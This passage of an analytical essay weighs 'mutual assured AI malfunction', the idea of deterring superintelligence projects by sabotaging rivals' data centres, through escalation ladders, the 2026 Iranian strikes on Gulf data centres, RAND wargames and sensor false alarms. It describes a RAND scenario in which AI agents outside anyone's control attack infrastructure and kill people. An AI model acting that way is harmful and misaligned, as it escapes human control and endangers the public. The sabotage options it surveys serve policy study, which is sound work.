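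However, Mazarr doubts that the window will close at a single moment. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, and thinks many of the benefits will take years to appear because people must still test discoveries and manufacture goods. This is hard to reconcile with the argument about a veto, because if progress is gradual and uneven, the leader will not suddenly become able to block every attack. Both arguments count against MAIM, but they rest on different assumptions about progress, and the danger of an early strike is much greater if progress comes in sudden leaps.

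Critics and supporters of MAIM also disagree about how fast an intelligence recursion would be. David Abecassis argues that one could finish in days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years. They add that if waiting for a recursion would leave too little time, states could use the same monitoring to set an earlier threshold. States would then have more time to act, but weaker evidence that the project was dangerous.

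*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), includes opposing views on whether a faster race would be safer. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. Sarah Kreps argues that the danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge one another, and that a quicker and more open race could shorten that period. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the danger because competitors cut corners on safety and security. A short race would give governments less time to misjudge a rival, but a frightened government would also have less time to check whether its fears are justified.

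Even a large lead in AI may give a state less of an advantage than it hopes. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* argues that AGI could produce a strategic surprise only if a state had built AGI applications into its armed forces. That takes time, which gives a rival the chance to respond by means other than sabotage.

### What the victim could still do

In nuclear strategy, the advantage of striking first depends on destroying the weapons the victim would use to retaliate. But a nuclear power that lost most of its AI compute in a strike on its data centres would still have its missiles and submarines, and a strong motive to consider using them.

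James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks an attacker could not disable those weapons as well, even with the help of advanced AI. The attacker would have to find and disable almost everything at once, in an operation it could not rehearse under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep control systems off any network and develop other ways of delivering warheads. Fearon concludes that even a state with huge economic and conventional advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

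The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* considers a more exotic plan in which tiny drones set off explosions to block missile launchers. It judges that the drones would probably miss some launchers, perhaps leaving dozens of warheads for retaliation. Past cyberattacks also give reason for caution about claims of total paralysis. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* notes that none has ever disabled a whole society, even during the war in Ukraine.

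The first-strike advantage from disabling compute is therefore probably much smaller than the advantage from a successful nuclear disarming strike. In the game, the victim's surviving arsenal makes going first more dangerous for the attacker. This holds only if the victim has nuclear weapons and its command systems do not depend on chips that the attacker can reach. If armies come to rely on a few large data centres to find targets and direct drones, a country could lose much of its conventional strength in one attack, and *L* would rise.

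Leaders might also believe that a disarming strike was possible when it was technically impossible. Mueller argues in the same collection by Kreps and colleagues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect the technology to do, regardless of what it can actually do. Brundage warns that a government that thought its nuclear deterrent was about to fail could feel compelled to strike first. Fearon's argument would reassure such a government only if its leaders knew and trusted it.

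### The case against MAIM, and the replies

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including an unmistakable red line and a retaliatory force that survives a first strike, and find none of them clearly present in the AI case. Unlike a nuclear launch, which is a single event, AI improves gradually, so a state can advance in small steps that each seem too minor to justify a war.

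Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line and that deterrence does not need exact thresholds. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems eager to test how destructive an attack would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threat tied to a word as vague as "AGI" would not work.

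The comparison with infrastructure is weaker than it looks. A power grid failure is visible, but a laboratory can move from AI-assisted to fully autonomous research in small steps that other governments don't see. Unless governments agree beforehand on what counts as autonomous, rivals might each sincerely believe that the other had crossed the line into autonomous research.

Wildeford and Delaney also find the threat of sabotage hard to believe, because the victim can deter the sabotage. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

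In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state facing a bid for total power can justify proportionate sabotage, and that it can make its threat believable by starting with mild interventions and then escalating. But if vague American threats have kept rivals from attacking the power grid, as in their own example, similar threats might keep rivals from attacking data centres, so ambiguity can protect an AI project at least as well as it supports the threat to sabotage one.

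Public opinion and diplomatic custom are another obstacle. Wildeford and Delaney observe that most governments see training an AI as ordinary business and a missile attack on a data centre as an outrage, and MAIM would require that view to change. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to, noting that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Their point is fair, but the change might come too late, and most of the world would see a state that acted before then as the aggressor.

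The RAND critics worry more about how the doctrine would affect a crisis. Mazarr recalls that they pictured each side watching the other's AI work "with an intensity verging on paranoia" because nobody would know when the critical moment had come. They called the likely result "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja, who blame this danger on the race itself, add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even start a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work. They present agreed escalation ladders, regular talks and verification as ways to make such a war less likely. This argument supports the measures well, and most of them would be useful under any policy. It gives less support to the threat to strike first, because making that threat public doctrine gives each government another reason to expect a strike, and in the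 game a small rise in that expectation can spread widely.

Rehman and his colleagues also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja instead apply that description to the pursuit of total dominance, and they regard a threat to stop it as self-defence. Yet the United States and China could each call its own project defensive and the other's a bid for dominance. The principle of self-defence would then permit both to strike, so it would not help them avoid a conflict.

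Finally, the RAND critics doubt that sabotage on the necessary scale is possible. Mazarr says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers could rebuild a damaged site or move the work elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja have a partial answer. The sites are large and the hardware supply is fragile, so an attacker might set back a large project without destroying everything, though permanently stopping a determined superpower would be much harder.

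### Keeping compute vulnerable on purpose

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. They fear that a secret and heavily protected race would cause panic. An unsigned reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, apparently from one of MAIM's originators, goes further and says states should work to preserve mutual vulnerability as the technology changes. States might agree, for example, to keep compute in a few large centres even when developers no longer needed to concentrate it.

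The United States and the Soviet Union once agreed to leave valuable assets exposed to each other's missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which they signed in May 1972, forbade either country to defend its whole territory against missiles. Each could protect only its capital and one field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each site. A 1974 protocol limited each country to one of these two areas.

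The reasoning behind the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was that a national missile defence might be too weak to stop a full attack but strong enough to stop the few missiles a rival had left after a first strike. A country with such a defence would have more reason to strike first, and its rival would have more reason to build extra missiles. When Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, made this argument to the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967, Kosygin objected that defence was moral, but his government signed the treaty five years later.

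The precedent shows that rivals can agree to remain vulnerable, but MAIM involves a different kind of vulnerability. The ABM Treaty left cities exposed to retaliation while both countries continued to protect their retaliatory weapons in silos and submarines. Under MAIM, the exposed asset is what the first attack would destroy. Mazarr makes the related criticism that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War, because peace then depended on each side knowing that it could not get away with a first strike.

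Hendrycks and Khoja find comparisons between MAIM and MAD unhelpful, since MAIM does not rely on retaliation and nuclear deterrence has held even when its textbook conditions were not met. This answers the objection that MAIM is a faulty copy of MAD, but it does not remove the incentive to act early, which comes from the target's exposure to attack.

A closer equivalent of the ABM Treaty would leave the largest training centres exposed and protect the computing that runs armed forces, hospitals and banks. Rivals could still stop a dangerous project, but a surprise attack would gain them much less. But the two kinds of computing are hard to tell apart. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describe the civilian and military uses of AI as deeply intertwined and often identical in function. A government could also move military work into the protected centres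 and then use them to train the system its rivals feared.

Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and that the United States hide, disperse, defend and duplicate parts of its AI infrastructure so that no attacker could expect to succeed. He emphasises resilience most because neither side trusts the other enough to rely on promises alone. Wildeford and Delaney sketch a harsher alternative, in which the United States hardens its projects, conceals their progress and commits in advance to massive retaliation. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

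Hardening has opposite effects on two of the motives for a first strike. It reduces what a state would lose in a surprise attack, so the state has less reason to strike first out of fear. But it also ends a rival's chance to stop a dangerous project. The risk may be greatest while the hardening is still under way, when the rival can see that its chance is passing. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that full protection would take significant time and effort. The promise of restraint in Mazarr's plan is meant to cover this period, and it is the part of the plan that depends most on trust.

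Owners have good reasons to protect their sites, whatever strategists recommend. After the attacks in the Gulf, few companies would leave a multibillion-dollar building open to cheap drones. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, treats AI infrastructure as "key terrain" to defend. Protection against drones and criminals would also hinder some sabotage by a rival state, so an agreement to stay vulnerable would have to specify which defences were acceptable.

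The ABM Treaty was also easy to leave. The United States gave six months' notice and withdrew in June 2002. If a state gave notice that it was leaving a similar agreement on compute, its rival might treat the notice period as the last chance to act. No such agreement is close. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) saw little sign in June 2026 of an American-Chinese treaty on AI arms control.

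### The CNAS report and the talk of strikes

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026, considers, among other things, when the United States might act first against a Chinese project. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration. The report takes no position on when AGI will arrive. It assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and examines the choices facing Washington and Beijing in four phases: when both are pursuing it, when one is close, when only one has it, and when both do.

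The published summary is more cautious than the headlines about it. Stokes writes that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to apply the technology to useful tasks at a reasonable cost, which might sometimes be unworkable. This weakens the case for preventive action, since a state that came second would lose less, and more slowly. He also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's.

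The CNAS report urges the United States to open diplomatic channels with China on AI and to put AGI on the agenda. But it also recommends that officials rehearse when and how Washington might block a Chinese AGI project, and that they prepare to copy or steal the technology if China develops it first. Neither the report's summary nor its list of recommendations mentions military strikes.

Wilkins (2026) writes in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that the body of the report goes further. He quotes a passage in which a "laggard state" tries to sabotage the leader's AGI systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack, another suggesting that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and a remark that data centres "can be bombed with conventional munitions". Describing these options is different from recommending them, but the descriptions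 might still worry an official in Beijing.

Stokes spoke separately at an online event on 3 September. A Chinese-language account, 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), relays a newspaper report that he urged the Defense Department and the National Security Agency to start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. That is advice to prepare for a decision, not to attack. The Star's headline, *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), was the one that spread, although the line beneath it mentioned only espionage and cyber options.

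The proposal drew hostile reactions. William Hartung, an American arms analyst, said that attacking Chinese data centres over how China might one day use them would be extremely reckless, 华侨网 reports. The same article acknowledges that a think tank's report is not a government decision but complains that such talk poisons the atmosphere. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-owned *Global Times*, threatened that China would answer an attack on its data centres with missiles against the American mainland, according to SETN's *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」*. Hu holds no government post, so his threat is weak evidence of Chinese policy. But Wildeford and Delaney had predicted this response, and it came before anyone in Washington had adopted the proposal.

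## How an attack on data centres could widen into war

Several steps would come between an attack on a data centre and a war, though Hu Xijin's threat of missiles omits them. Engineers would have to notice that something was wrong, officials would have to work out the cause, and a leader would have to choose a reply. Any of these steps could make the crisis worse, even if the attacker wanted only to stop one project.

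### The first hours after a shutdown

If a third of the chips in a large training centre stopped working, the engineers on duty would suspect a fault, because faults are common. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, about one every three hours. Hendrycks and colleagues add that the outcome of a training run is hard to predict even when the software has no bugs, so a government may mistake mild sabotage for bad luck, in which case it will not retaliate.

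Suspicion of an attack grows if a second data centre fails within the hour, because independent accidents rarely coincide. However, one faulty software update can also stop many sites at once. Engineers may disconnect other centres to protect them, which is sensible but enlarges the outage. The rival's intelligence officers may notice the disconnections, which could look like preparation for starting a war.

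By the third hour, national leaders are involved. The shutdown could be a fault, a limited act against one AI project, or the first attack in a war. Examining the broken machines will not distinguish between the last two, because the initial damage could be the same. Officials will look for other signs, such as ships leaving port or trouble with military communications. Although they would probably find few in a quiet month, they would find many during a dispute over Taiwan, and many of those would have innocent explanations.

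The affected state's leaders can protest in private, sabotage something in return, or launch an armed attack. A private protest is the safest reply if the outage was a fault or a limited attack, but it wastes time if a war has begun. Fear of a second attack pushes leaders towards faster and heavier replies. A government that has publicly blamed a rival will also find it hard to do nothing.

A government can escalate a conflict even if it intends only to match the harm it has suffered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every attack does 50% more harm than the attacker intends, because it disrupts services the attacker did not know about. An attack meant to do 10 units of harm does 15. The victim replies with one meant to do 15, which does 22.5, and the sixth attack in the exchange does about 114. The growth stops only if each government intends no more than two-thirds of the harm it has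 suffered, and an angry government would find that restraint difficult.

### The ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy*

Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of an escalation ladder for MAIM, with five rungs and a threshold between each rung and the next.

| Rung | Examples | Threshold below it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Espionage | Spying on AI developers' messages, devices and buildings | None |
| 2. Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, degrading training runs, making chips fail more often | Covert sabotage |
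| 3. Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, deleting code | Overt sabotage |
| 4. Physical attack | Attacks with weapons on data centres or their power plants | Kinetic, meaning physical force |
| 5. Broader hostilities | Large-scale attack on many data centres, threats to assets unrelated to AI | Broader hostilities |

They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, and they want states to get better at cyber sabotage so that no government has to resort to missiles.

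Covert sabotage can become overt without the attacker choosing it, because the attacker does not control how long the operation stays secret. An operation begun secretly in January might be exposed in June, when the victim's investigators publish their findings. The victim would then be reacting to months of deception as well as to the damage.

The example ladder's treatment of power plants is another weak point. It reserves threats against non-AI assets for the top rung but allows attacks on power plants two rungs lower. If a plant also supplies a city, residents who lose power may reasonably conclude that the attacker has already reached the top rung.

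Hendrycks and colleagues advise building large AI data centres in remote places to limit deaths from any attack, which they compare to nuclear powers putting missile silos far from major cities. Fewer deaths should also make a restrained reply easier. Researchers who ran crisis wargames at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, predicted that players in future games would choose a strong military response only after many deaths (CSIS, 2025). They also predicted that players would be more cautious towards a near-equal power than towards a weaker one such as Iran.

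Building new data centres in remote places would not protect people who live near existing centres in cities, such as Colossus 2 in Memphis. A remote centre can also serve a distant hospital, so an attack on it could still harm people who depend on it. Leaders would also find it easier to order an attack that would kill almost nobody. Remote siting would probably make each attack less deadly but attacks somewhat more likely, and nobody has shown which effect would be larger.

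### When one building serves many users

Strategists use the term "entanglement" when nuclear and conventional forces, or soldiers and civilians, depend on the same equipment, so that an attack on one harms the other. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar, has applied it to early-warning satellites and communication links that serve both kinds of force. Data centres raise the same problem but have many more users.

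Ukraine runs its Delta battlefield system on a public cloud, and Amazon hosts the Maven system that Palantir built for the US military, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Kahn (2026) adds in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that Pentagon networks use the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps.

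An attacker cannot look up which building does which work. RUSI explains that cloud companies do not publish lists of their customers or say where they place each job, and that they can move jobs between regions with little interruption. After a first attack, a company might move hospital records or military logistics into a building that previously held neither, so a target list could be out of date within a day. Attacks on centres that only train models would be less likely to disrupt such services, but most of the largest owners of AI compute also rent capacity to other firms.

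The victim may know little more than the attacker about which services depend on a data centre. RUSI's analysts say that most governments lack a detailed picture of which critical services rely on which cloud sites. In the first hours of an outage, officials may learn what a site supported only as hospitals, banks and military bases report trouble. An attack on one AI project would then look like a spreading attack on the whole country.

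The most dangerous case is an attack that disrupts nuclear warning systems. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review included attacks on nuclear command and warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might justify a nuclear response. Russia's published policy since 2020 has listed attacks on critical government or military sites that would disrupt its nuclear response among those that could lead it to use nuclear weapons. No public evidence shows that any nuclear power runs its missile warning in a commercial AI data centre, but a saboteur who disabled a power supply or communication link that a data centre shared with a warning system could unintentionally carry out an attack of the kind either policy describes.

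International law gives data centres limited protection. RUSI's analysts write that a military may lawfully attack one that serves both soldiers and civilians if the military benefit outweighs the civilian harm, but an attacker who doesn't know what runs inside can hardly weigh the two.

### Access discovered before an attack

A state that wants to be able to sabotage a data centre at short notice usually has to gain access to the centre's systems in advance. The victim may discover that access before it has done any harm, and must then judge what it was for.

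In February 2024, American security agencies reported that a Chinese state hacking group known as Volt Typhoon had penetrated organisations in communications, energy, transport and water, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. Partly because the choice of victims did not fit ordinary espionage, the agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. China denied involvement and called the accusation American disinformation. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that, at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan.

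A state can use the same access to a rival's networks to spy, to hold a threat in reserve, or to prepare an imminent attack. Its purpose depends on its intentions, which can change quickly. Ben Buchanan, an American scholar of cyber conflict, called this the cybersecurity dilemma. A state may break into a rival's networks to defend itself, but the rival cannot safely assume that the intrusion is defensive.

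The US government responded to Volt Typhoon by exposing the group and removing its malicious software from hundreds of American routers under a court order. That restraint is encouraging, but the discovery came in peacetime. If investigators found the same access to power and water systems during a blockade of Taiwan, American leaders might take it as a sign that an attack was hours away. The intruder would also have a reason to act quickly, because it would soon lose its access once the victim began cleaning its networks.

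MAIM depends on each state having access to the other's AI projects, so discovering intrusions would be a normal part of the regime. An intruder in a data centre that serves many customers might also be able to damage far more than an AI project, and the victim would have only the intruder's word that it did not intend to.

### Osirak, Syria and Natanz

Past attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest equivalent, since they aimed to stop a project before it succeeded. Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. Iraq did not retaliate, but it was already at war with Iran and had few ways to reach Israel. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that Iraq's nuclear programme had lacked direction before the raid, and that the raid led Iraq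 to pursue it secretly and with determination.

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in eastern Syria that it believed to be a reactor, but it did not admit the attack until 2018. Syria denied that the building was a reactor and did not retaliate. Israel's silence probably helped prevent retaliation, because the Syrian president did not have to respond to a public boast.

Iran did not respond with armed force to Stuxnet, the program that damaged centrifuges at Natanz. American officials later blamed Iran for cyberattacks on American banks and Saudi Aramco. These may have been partly a response to Stuxnet. The program also spread well beyond its target. The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by September 2010, though Stuxnet was built to do damage only at particular industrial sites.

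None of these attacks led to a war, which supports the view that states can sabotage a dangerous project without losing control of events. But in each case a country with nuclear weapons, or one widely believed to have them, attacked a country without them, so these cases don't show how China would respond to an American attack, or the United States to a Chinese one.

### The Gulf data centres in 2026

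The Iranian drones that struck Amazon's data centres on 1 March 2026 did more lasting damage than the first reports suggested. Besides the fires and power cuts, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, reported structural damage and water damage from firefighting (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*). Two of the three "availability zones" in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), separate groups of data centres meant to back one another up, went offline (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*). The strikes disrupted banks, payment services and ride-hailing apps in the Gulf for more than 24 hours (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

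AWS told customers to move their work to other regions. On 30 April it said that restoration would take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*. On 15 September it said it could not recover anything held only in its Bahrain region or only in one of the UAE zones, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) and Haranas' *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). By then, most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or surviving copies, and AWS was replacing the equipment.

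Backup arrangements coped with some of the damage but then failed. Mike Chapple, a professor of information technology, told Chan that Amazon could lose one data centre with little trouble, but that losing several in a zone might leave too little capacity for the remaining work. In Bahrain the damage spread across several zones and exceeded what the company had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Attacking one more building may therefore cause much more harm than attacking the first did.

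Iran's purpose is unclear. Iran's Fars News Agency said the country deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to reveal the site's role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work, but RUSI attributes the damage there to debris from a nearby strike. RUSI's analysts think Iran very probably meant to hit the UAE sites but did not know whether they handled military work. They suggest it wanted to harm America's Gulf partners, learn what the sites did, and disrupt daily life. Kahn reports that it is unknown whether the attack affected American military computing.

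The list of targets then grew on both sides. After the United States and Israel bombed data centres in Tehran, a further attack in March hit the data centre of Bank Sepah, which reportedly pays Iranian soldiers (W.Media, *Bank data center targetted in Iran*, 2026). Iranian state television argued that the enemy had widened the range of legitimate targets by attacking a bank (Tech Newsday, *U.S. tech companies named as targets in Iran escalation warning*). On 31 March the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, named 18 American technology firms as targets (The Next Web, *Iran’s Revolutionary Guards just named 18 US tech firms as military targets*, 2026).

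Two days later the Guards claimed to have hit Oracle in Dubai and Amazon in Bahrain. IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* notes that nobody could independently verify either claim at the time. But Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed that an Iranian attack had set fire to a company's facility, according to UNN's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain*. In July the Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central site in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Euronews' *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that neither Amazon nor the Bahraini and American governments had responded.

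These attacks show how quickly each attack on civilian infrastructure can become the other side's excuse for the next. They do not show that sabotage of a training centre would start a war, because Iran was not trying to stop an AI project. The attacks may also lead states to bury data centres, which would then take heavier weapons to destroy. The UAE is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, though Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying a centre makes construction take three to five times longer.

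### Does it help to publish the ladder?

Hendrycks and colleagues want rival states to make their escalation ladders clear to one another, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of something worse. If a government recognised an attack as the third step on a known escalation ladder, it could stop the targeted project and expect the attacks to stop too.

But a leader who has promised to escalate must do so or look weak. A victim that knows the next step is a missile strike also has a reason to act before it happens. And publishing an escalation ladder cannot clarify its covert steps, because a state that announces its sabotage gives up secrecy.

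The warning that Iran's Revolutionary Guards issued on 31 March did not stop the war, and within two days they said they had carried it out. On 3 April an Iranian general published a video with satellite pictures of Stargate UAE, a huge AI campus planned for Abu Dhabi, and said Iran would strike it if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants, Small Wars Journal reports. W.Media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026) describes the same threat. In July, after American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, the Guards announced retaliation against Amazon's site in Bahrain, according to W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). The April threat had named a different country and company, so it was a poor guide to what Iran would claim to have hit.

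One war is weak evidence, and only one side made the threats, during the fighting, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind an understanding reached beforehand. Still, the Syrian case suggests that vagueness can sometimes be safer, because it lets a victim hold back from retaliating without losing face. States might do better to publish what they will not attack, such as hospitals and nuclear command. This would help a victim recognise that an attack was limited, without obliging anyone to escalate.

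### What officials did in RAND's exercises

RAND has run a series of exercises called "Day After AGI", in which players act as the American president's senior security advisers during an imagined AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions of a scenario named Robot Insurgency, each played by a group of 11 to 14. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. One group had a single official among its 12 players, while another consisted entirely of officials.

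In the game, the players first learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks had occurred around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in game time, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had done it.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI had escaped, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They recognised that the United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation in the same week.

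Uncertainty about further attacks made the players more willing to respond aggressively. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. In the first hours of a real shutdown, such steps would give a government time to find the culprit. But the players doubted that the government could shut down particular systems quickly.

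Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on six sessions of another scenario, Two Moonshots. China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, then an American company says it has reached AGI first and asks for government help. Players' views on whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage shaped how seriously they considered steps that might endanger stability with China, and those who expected such an advantage favoured more aggressive action. Players who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

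Such games are good at showing what officials would need to know and which plans they lack, and RAND presents them that way. They can't show how likely war is, because the players knew that nobody would die, the designers chose the crisis, and RAND made small changes to Robot Insurgency between sessions. Nobody played the Chinese government, so the games didn't show how China might respond to American moves. Neither scenario opened with a rival disabling American AI data centres. The finding about blame probably applies to that case too, since it depends on the choices available rather than the details of the story, but this hasn't been tested.

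### Could the fighting stay limited?

The case for limited sabotage is that a government trying to stop a training run can start with the mildest method that might work. Hendrycks and colleagues expect cyberattacks to cause little diplomatic damage if they leave few traces. Experience gives them some support, since even attacks on a nuclear power's most sensitive equipment have not always led to disaster. Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar in May 2024 and several nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But those attacks took place in a war already under way, and Russia had strong reasons to avoid a wider one with NATO.

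*Against racing to AGI* doubts that states could limit themselves to milder attacks, such as cyberattacks. Severe, precisely targeted cyberattacks have been rare, even in wars between capable states, and AI could help a developer find and repair weaknesses in its own systems. A government might then wrongly conclude that a rival was training its most advanced system in a particular data centre, and fire missiles at it. Deterrence also requires every important decision-maker to understand the threat, and there may always be one who has not heard of it. This is more likely than it was with nuclear weapons, because each advance in AI changes the level of danger that governments are supposed to recognise.

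The same paper argues that racing to build AGI could also lead to nuclear war. Large numbers of autonomous weapons might attack nuclear forces or their command systems. Better intelligence might reveal where a state's submarines and missiles are, and the state might put them on hair-trigger alert for fear of losing them. Military decisions might become too fast for a telephone call to prevent a mistake. A race would increase each of these risks by leaving governments less time to negotiate safeguards. The authors say they cannot tell whether racing or deterrence by sabotage carries the higher nuclear risk.

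That is a fair verdict on the two policies as a whole, but the risk that sabotage leads to war depends greatly on how severe the sabotage is. Espionage and hidden interference with a training run have a long record of ending without war. A missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre has no precedent. The victim would be a nuclear-armed state whose citizens had been killed, and it would have only a few hours to decide whether more missiles were coming. A race also makes such a strike more likely, because it gives the trailing state a motive to attack and encourages the leading state to build defences that block milder sabotage.

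## How the capability could be triggered by error or by one reckless leader

A data centre might also shut down even if its owner has broken no rule and no rival has planned an attack. A faulty sensor could trigger the disabling capability, or a leader could use it for personal or political ends. Better evidence and slower procedures reduce errors, but they do much less to restrain a leader who knows the owner has broken no rule.

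### From a sensor reading to a shutdown

A treaty might have inspectors fit each declared data centre with equipment that records power use and network traffic. Software would compare the record with the pattern of a forbidden training run and raise an alarm if they matched. An analyst would judge whether the alarm was credible, and officials would decide whether to act. If they did, a command would go out to the chips.

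A mistake can occur at any stage. A meter may give wrong readings, or the software may mistake a permitted job for a forbidden one. The analyst may trust the software too readily, or the officials may hear about the alarm but not the analyst's doubts. A fault in the command system may even stop the chips without an order.

Under MAIM, governments would monitor their rivals with spies instead of meters, and disable their computing infrastructure through sabotage instead of a shutdown command. Errors are probably more likely under MAIM, because a government can't easily ask its rival to explain suspicious evidence without revealing how it got that evidence.

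### Why most alarms could be false

If violations are rare, most alarms from even a good sensor will be false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in every 10,000 daily checks takes place during a violation. The sensor detects 99% of violations and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. Over a million checks, it would catch 99 of 100 violations and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms would be real.

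If inspectors checked 100 sites every day, they would face a false alarm about every ten days. They could instead act only when two different sensors raised the alarm together. If the sensors' errors were independent, both would give a false alarm in one check in a million. A million checks would then produce about one false double alarm and 98 real ones, so about 99% of double alarms would be real. Across the 100 sites, a false double alarm would occur about once in 27 years. But the inspectors would miss 2% of violations instead of 1%.

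Faults that affect both sensors remove most of this gain. Two power meters from the same manufacturer might fail in the same heatwave, or two teams of analysts might rely on the same mistaken informant. If only a tenth of each sensor's false alarms had a shared cause, a million checks would produce about 100 false double alarms, and only half of all double alarms would be real. If every false alarm had a shared cause, that share would fall to 9%, the same as with one sensor.

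The result also depends on how common violations are, which nobody will know. By the same arithmetic, an official who believed during a crisis that one check in 100 would find a violation should think a single alarm 91% likely to be real. The sensor would be no more accurate than before, and most of the official's confidence would come from a suspicion that might be wrong.

### The nuclear false alarms

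Nuclear warning systems had the same difficulty, since computer faults were far more common than nuclear attacks. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the American-Canadian command that watches for missiles, falsely showed a large Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which a president would direct a nuclear war, without the president on board. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that leaders decided against retaliation six minutes later, when satellite data did not confirm any incoming missiles.

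According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software simulating an attack was running as a test of NORAD's computers, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. The usual explanation is instead that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the precise failure.

In his memoirs, the former CIA director Robert Gates wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was a minute away from calling President Carter when he learned that the alarm was false. Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, and the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes a separate false warning, of a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon, which reached Brzezinski's aide William Odom, so the details of the famous story deserve some caution.

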